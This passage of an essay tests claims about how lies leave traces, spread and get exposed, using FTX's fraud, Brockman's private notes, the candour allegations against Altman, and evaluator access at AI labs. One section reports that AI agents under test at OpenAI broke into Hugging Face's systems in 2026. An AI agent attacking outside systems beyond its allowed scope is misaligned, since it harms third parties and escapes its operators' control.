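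Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators examine. It also raises the problem of independence, since Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. An evaluator that could lose other business by publishing unfavorable findings has a reason not to look for them.

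OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible because Altman's pledge went further than the accord. As of late November, METR had close to employee-level access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had begun a more limited first phase.

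These evaluators can check what a company says about its tests, accidents and safeguards. They can do much less to check a forecast, though they may learn what employees privately expect, because Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. The pledges also apply only to companies that build AI. If a small non-profit like the one Yudkowsky worked for in 2008 exaggerates, it is still up to donors, critics and former staff to notice.

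## Cases from AI organizations and their funders

In February 2022, the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund, which soon became one of the largest funders of AI safety work. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers and lenders. By contrast, the disputes about honesty at OpenAI rest on private notes and contested testimony, and no court has found that anyone there lied.

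### The missing money at FTX

FTX told customers that the money they deposited for trading remained theirs. Bankman-Fried also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was spending those deposits. His co-founder Gary Wang, who pleaded guilty, testified that FTX's software had let Alameda withdraw billions of dollars more than it had deposited.

In the spring of 2022 cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and lenders started asking Alameda for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that by mid-June it owed FTX's customers about $10 billion, as Blockworks' *He said, she said* reports. Then Genesis, which had lent Alameda hundreds of millions of dollars, asked for an up-to-date balance sheet. According to Michigan Public (2023), Bankman-Fried suggested that Ellison find "alternate ways to present the information", and she prepared seven versions. The Block's *Caroline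 Ellison prepared 7 different balance sheets to present to Genesis* (2023) reports that he apparently chose one that left out $9.9 billion owed to FTX's customers.

To keep up its earlier deception, Alameda had to lie in response to Genesis's request. The true figures would have shown how much Alameda owed FTX, and if Alameda had refused to answer, Genesis might have demanded its money at once. Ellison also said they were afraid Genesis would share the true figures with others, according to Newsio (2023).

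Blockworks' *SBF demanded 7 versions of Alameda’s balance sheet, Ellison testifies* reports that Ellison told the jury she "didn't want to be dishonest" but didn't want lenders to know the truth either. People in that position often look for a true statement that misleads. But a balance sheet is supposed to list everything a firm owes, so leaving out $10 billion made Alameda's false.

The balance sheet was one of a series of false or misleading statements that began soon after FTX opened.

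| Date | Statement | What the evidence at trial showed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Bankman-Fried tweets that Alameda's account is just like everyone else's | The same day, FTX changed its software so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero |
| June 2022 | Alameda sends Genesis a balance sheet | It leaves out about $10 billion owed to FTX's customers |
| 6 November 2022 | Ellison tweets that Alameda has repaid most of its loans | Alameda had used FTX customers' money to repay them |
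| 7 November 2022 | Bankman-Fried tweets that "FTX is fine" and can cover all client holdings | About $8 billion of customers' money was missing |

The November statements came after the news site CoinDesk published details from a leaked Alameda balance sheet on 2 November. The balance sheet showed that much of the firm's wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had created. A rival exchange, Binance, announced that it would sell its FTT, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX halted withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

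An exchange that has only half of its customers' money can pay everyone who asks, as long as customers don't withdraw more than half of the money at once. For three years, few enough people asked. Then thousands of customers tested the claim that their money was there simply by asking for it, which didn't require them to suspect fraud or understand a balance sheet. Within a week, the chance that the claim would be checked rose from almost zero to near certainty, and the exchange couldn't produce the cash by telling more lies.

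Bankman-Fried testified that he had made serious mistakes but hadn't defrauded anyone. His lawyers later pointed out that the bankruptcy estate had recovered enough to repay customers what their accounts were worth when FTX failed. That recovery doesn't mean FTX had the money in November 2022. The jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

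Ellison had pleaded guilty to seven counts, so she had a reason to please the prosecutors. But Bloomberg's *FTX Latest* (2023) reports that Wang agreed Bankman-Fried was ultimately responsible for the misuse of customers' money. The jury also saw the spreadsheets and the software.

FTX is one of the few cases that support the trace, spread and exposure claims together. Its relevance to the rule claim is less obvious. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that view. She also said he would be willing to flip a coin if tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. The world would have about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving ten of those flips, although each flip improves the average result.

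If Ellison described Bankman-Fried correctly, he might have taken customers' money even with an accurate estimate of the risk, whereas the usual explanation of a liar's ruin is that he underestimated it. A rule he refused to reconsider case by case could have stopped him even if better information about the risk could not. But a rule against taking customers' money would have been enough, so his case is weak evidence on whether people should also give up small lies.

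### Grantees who had told no lie

By September 2022, the Future Fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already hired people or turned down other work.

Those who had already been paid had a different problem, because the money might belong to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, said it would return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the effective altruism movement, agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also went to court to get records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million.

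Honesty did not protect any of these organizations, because someone else told the lies. Suppose exposure would do 1,000 units of harm to a liar and 9,000 to other people. Even if he estimated the chance of exposure perfectly, a selfish calculation would include only a tenth of the harm. The harm to others is a good moral reason for a stricter rule against lying when people depend on the liar, but not a reason for a selfish liar to stop.

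*Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues at Alameda had told leaders in effective altruism, as early as 2018, that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy. Their warnings were about how he ran Alameda before FTX existed, so they can't have been about the later fraud. Effective Ventures said that an outside law firm had found no evidence that anyone at the organization knew of the fraud. Failing to pass on the warnings wasn't lying, but it kept donors and grantees from asking questions that might have helped them.

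### Brockman's notes on the nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and received $38 million from Elon Musk in its early years. By 2017 its founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed. Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. In 2024 Musk sued, saying that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the promise that led him to give the money.

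His lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes. On 6 November 2017 Brockman had written that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A B-corp, as he used the term, is a company that can make profits but is also bound to a social purpose.)

Some journalists misreported this. The Next Web wrote that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission "a lie", but he was describing a promise he didn't want to make. Tom's Hardware dropped the word "not" from another line, which made Brockman seem to find it "super clear" how they would get to a B-corp.

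He was also a little hard on himself. A promise is a lie only if the speaker doesn't mean to keep it when he makes it. Founders who sincerely promised to remain a nonprofit and changed their minds three months later would have broken a promise but not lied. But the change would be good evidence that they had never meant it, and Musk could reasonably have concluded that they had lied.

Other lines Brockman wrote look worse. He said of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also expected Musk to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. The second line could describe a plan to deceive Musk or a fear of how things would turn out. Even if it was a plan, it was one to hide a wish, which can be done by keeping quiet.

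OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) contains longer extracts and the company's reading of them. Musk had wanted Brockman and another founder, Ilya Sutskever, to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit staff away. Brockman thought it would be deceptive to accept and later convert the nonprofit without Musk's approval, so the two never accepted. The company says "No one ever lied to Elon" and that Musk and his key staff knew the two preferred a for-profit.

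OpenAI also accuses Musk's lawyers of selective quotation. They wrote in a filing that Musk had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. In the notes of that call, he asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a B-corp or another kind of company. But OpenAI chose its extracts too, and one of them has a gap in the middle. Readers therefore have evidence selected by two sides that want opposite conclusions, which is still better than having only one side's selection.

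The best evidence for Musk is what other people told him. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, his link to OpenAI, emailed him that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Brockman may have meant this in September and changed his mind by November. If so, the assurance was true when he gave it, and the important question is whether he let Musk keep relying on it.

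In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the fraud claims. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, a blog about AI lawsuits). At that stage a judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably take that view. No jury considered it, because Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Two claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

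Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed the claims (AP, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). She said that substantial evidence supported the finding (Fortune, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

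Nobody has established a lie here, so the case can't support the spread or exposure claims. It gives some support to the trace claim, since Brockman could hardly have foreseen that a federal judge would quote his private notes eight years later. But a man trying to avoid a false promise might write much the same notes as one planning to make it. The famous sentence is therefore about equally likely in either case, and may even favour Brockman a little, because a person who is content to lie has less reason to worry about what he "cannot say".

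According to OpenAI, its founders refused to make a promise they might break. They still faced a three-week trial in which the other side used the notes against them, but if OpenAI's account is right, the notes also gave it something true to publish in its defence.

### The charge that Altman wasn't candid

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023 because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no example. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

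A person can fail to be candid by lying, misleading people or keeping quiet. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, Altman had kept quiet about it. She also said that executives had given the board evidence of him lying, which is a more serious charge.

Witnesses made that charge under oath when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026. Sutskever, a board member in 2023, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). The memo ran to 52 pages, and *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (The Star, 2026) reports that he spent a year collecting the material. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said in recorded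 testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

In her most specific allegation, Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new AI model didn't need to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to Peters in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*. She made sure the model went through the board anyway, TechYes reports. If her account is accurate, this is a good example of the trace claim, because the lawyers knew what they had decided and worked for the same company. The false statement would also have failed at its purpose, since the review went ahead.

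Altman said he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that, when asked about his dismissal, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board. Daily Journal reports that he also doubted a lack of candour was the board's full reason for dismissing him, since the board had asked him to come back the next morning.

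Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley. Suppose each account is three times as likely if Altman was dishonest as if he was honest. Four independent accounts would multiply the odds that he was dishonest by 81. But Toner said the board's decision began with concerns that Sutskever confided, and Sutskever and Murati had long discussed removing Altman. If all four views came from one complaint, together they would multiply the odds by little more than 3. The right factor is probably somewhere in between, since Murati also described things Altman had said to her directly. She and Sutskever have both since founded competing AI companies, which is another reason for some caution.

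The law firm WilmerHale had investigated the dismissal for a committee of OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the dismissal had not come from concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but had not made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

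According to the summary, the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons. This means the directors believed Altman hadn't been candid, but it doesn't establish that they were right. The finding that the board's concerns "did not mandate removal" doesn't establish that he had told the truth, either. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024) reports. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, according to OODA Loop (2024), so outsiders can't check the summary against it.

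The trial didn't settle the matter either, because the jury only had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. The case therefore conditionally supports the trace claim but gives almost no support to the spread claim, since nobody has described a chain of lies in which each one protected the one before it.

Altman's case counts somewhat against the exposure claim, at least the part about consequences. If the allegations are true, senior colleagues discovered Altman's lies and told the board, and he lost his job for less than a week. Sutskever later signed a letter supporting his return because he thought the company might otherwise be destroyed. When so many people depend on a leader, they may keep him despite distrusting him because removing him would do more harm. If the allegations are false, an honest man lost his job because his colleagues thought he was lying, a risk that honesty doesn't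 remove.

### What Hugging Face could see

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, according to the technical report it published in August. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, published their own reports on the same day as OpenAI's. Nobody alleges that anyone lied about the break-in.

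During the four days after the disclosure, an OpenAI spokesman could have said in good faith, but mistakenly, that the company was not involved. An organization that doesn't yet know what its systems have done is safer saying that it is still checking, because an honest denial can look like a lie once the facts come out.

The incident is useful evidence for the trace claim because the victim held some of the traces. A company misreporting an internal test may control all the records, but the victim of an attack has records that the company may not have seen and can't delete. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the attack, it would have needed a story that fit those records, and the victim had already told the public. But the attack was unusually noticeable, and a victim with weaker security might not have spotted anything. Since OpenAI didn't deny its part, the incident can't show how a false denial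 would have spread or been discovered.

### If the market had recovered

These cases became public because somebody leaked a balance sheet, a rival sued, a board fired its chief executive and a company reported a break-in. The FTX fraud could easily have stayed hidden for longer. FTX and Alameda had put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, the bankruptcy estate sold the shares two years later for more than $1.3 billion, and cryptocurrency prices recovered too. If the balance sheet hadn't leaked, Alameda might have repaid enough of its debt that customers never noticed the money had been missing. Genesis would have filed away a false document, and the Future Fund might still be making grants. The public record doesn't include any lies at AI organizations that have stayed hidden in this way.
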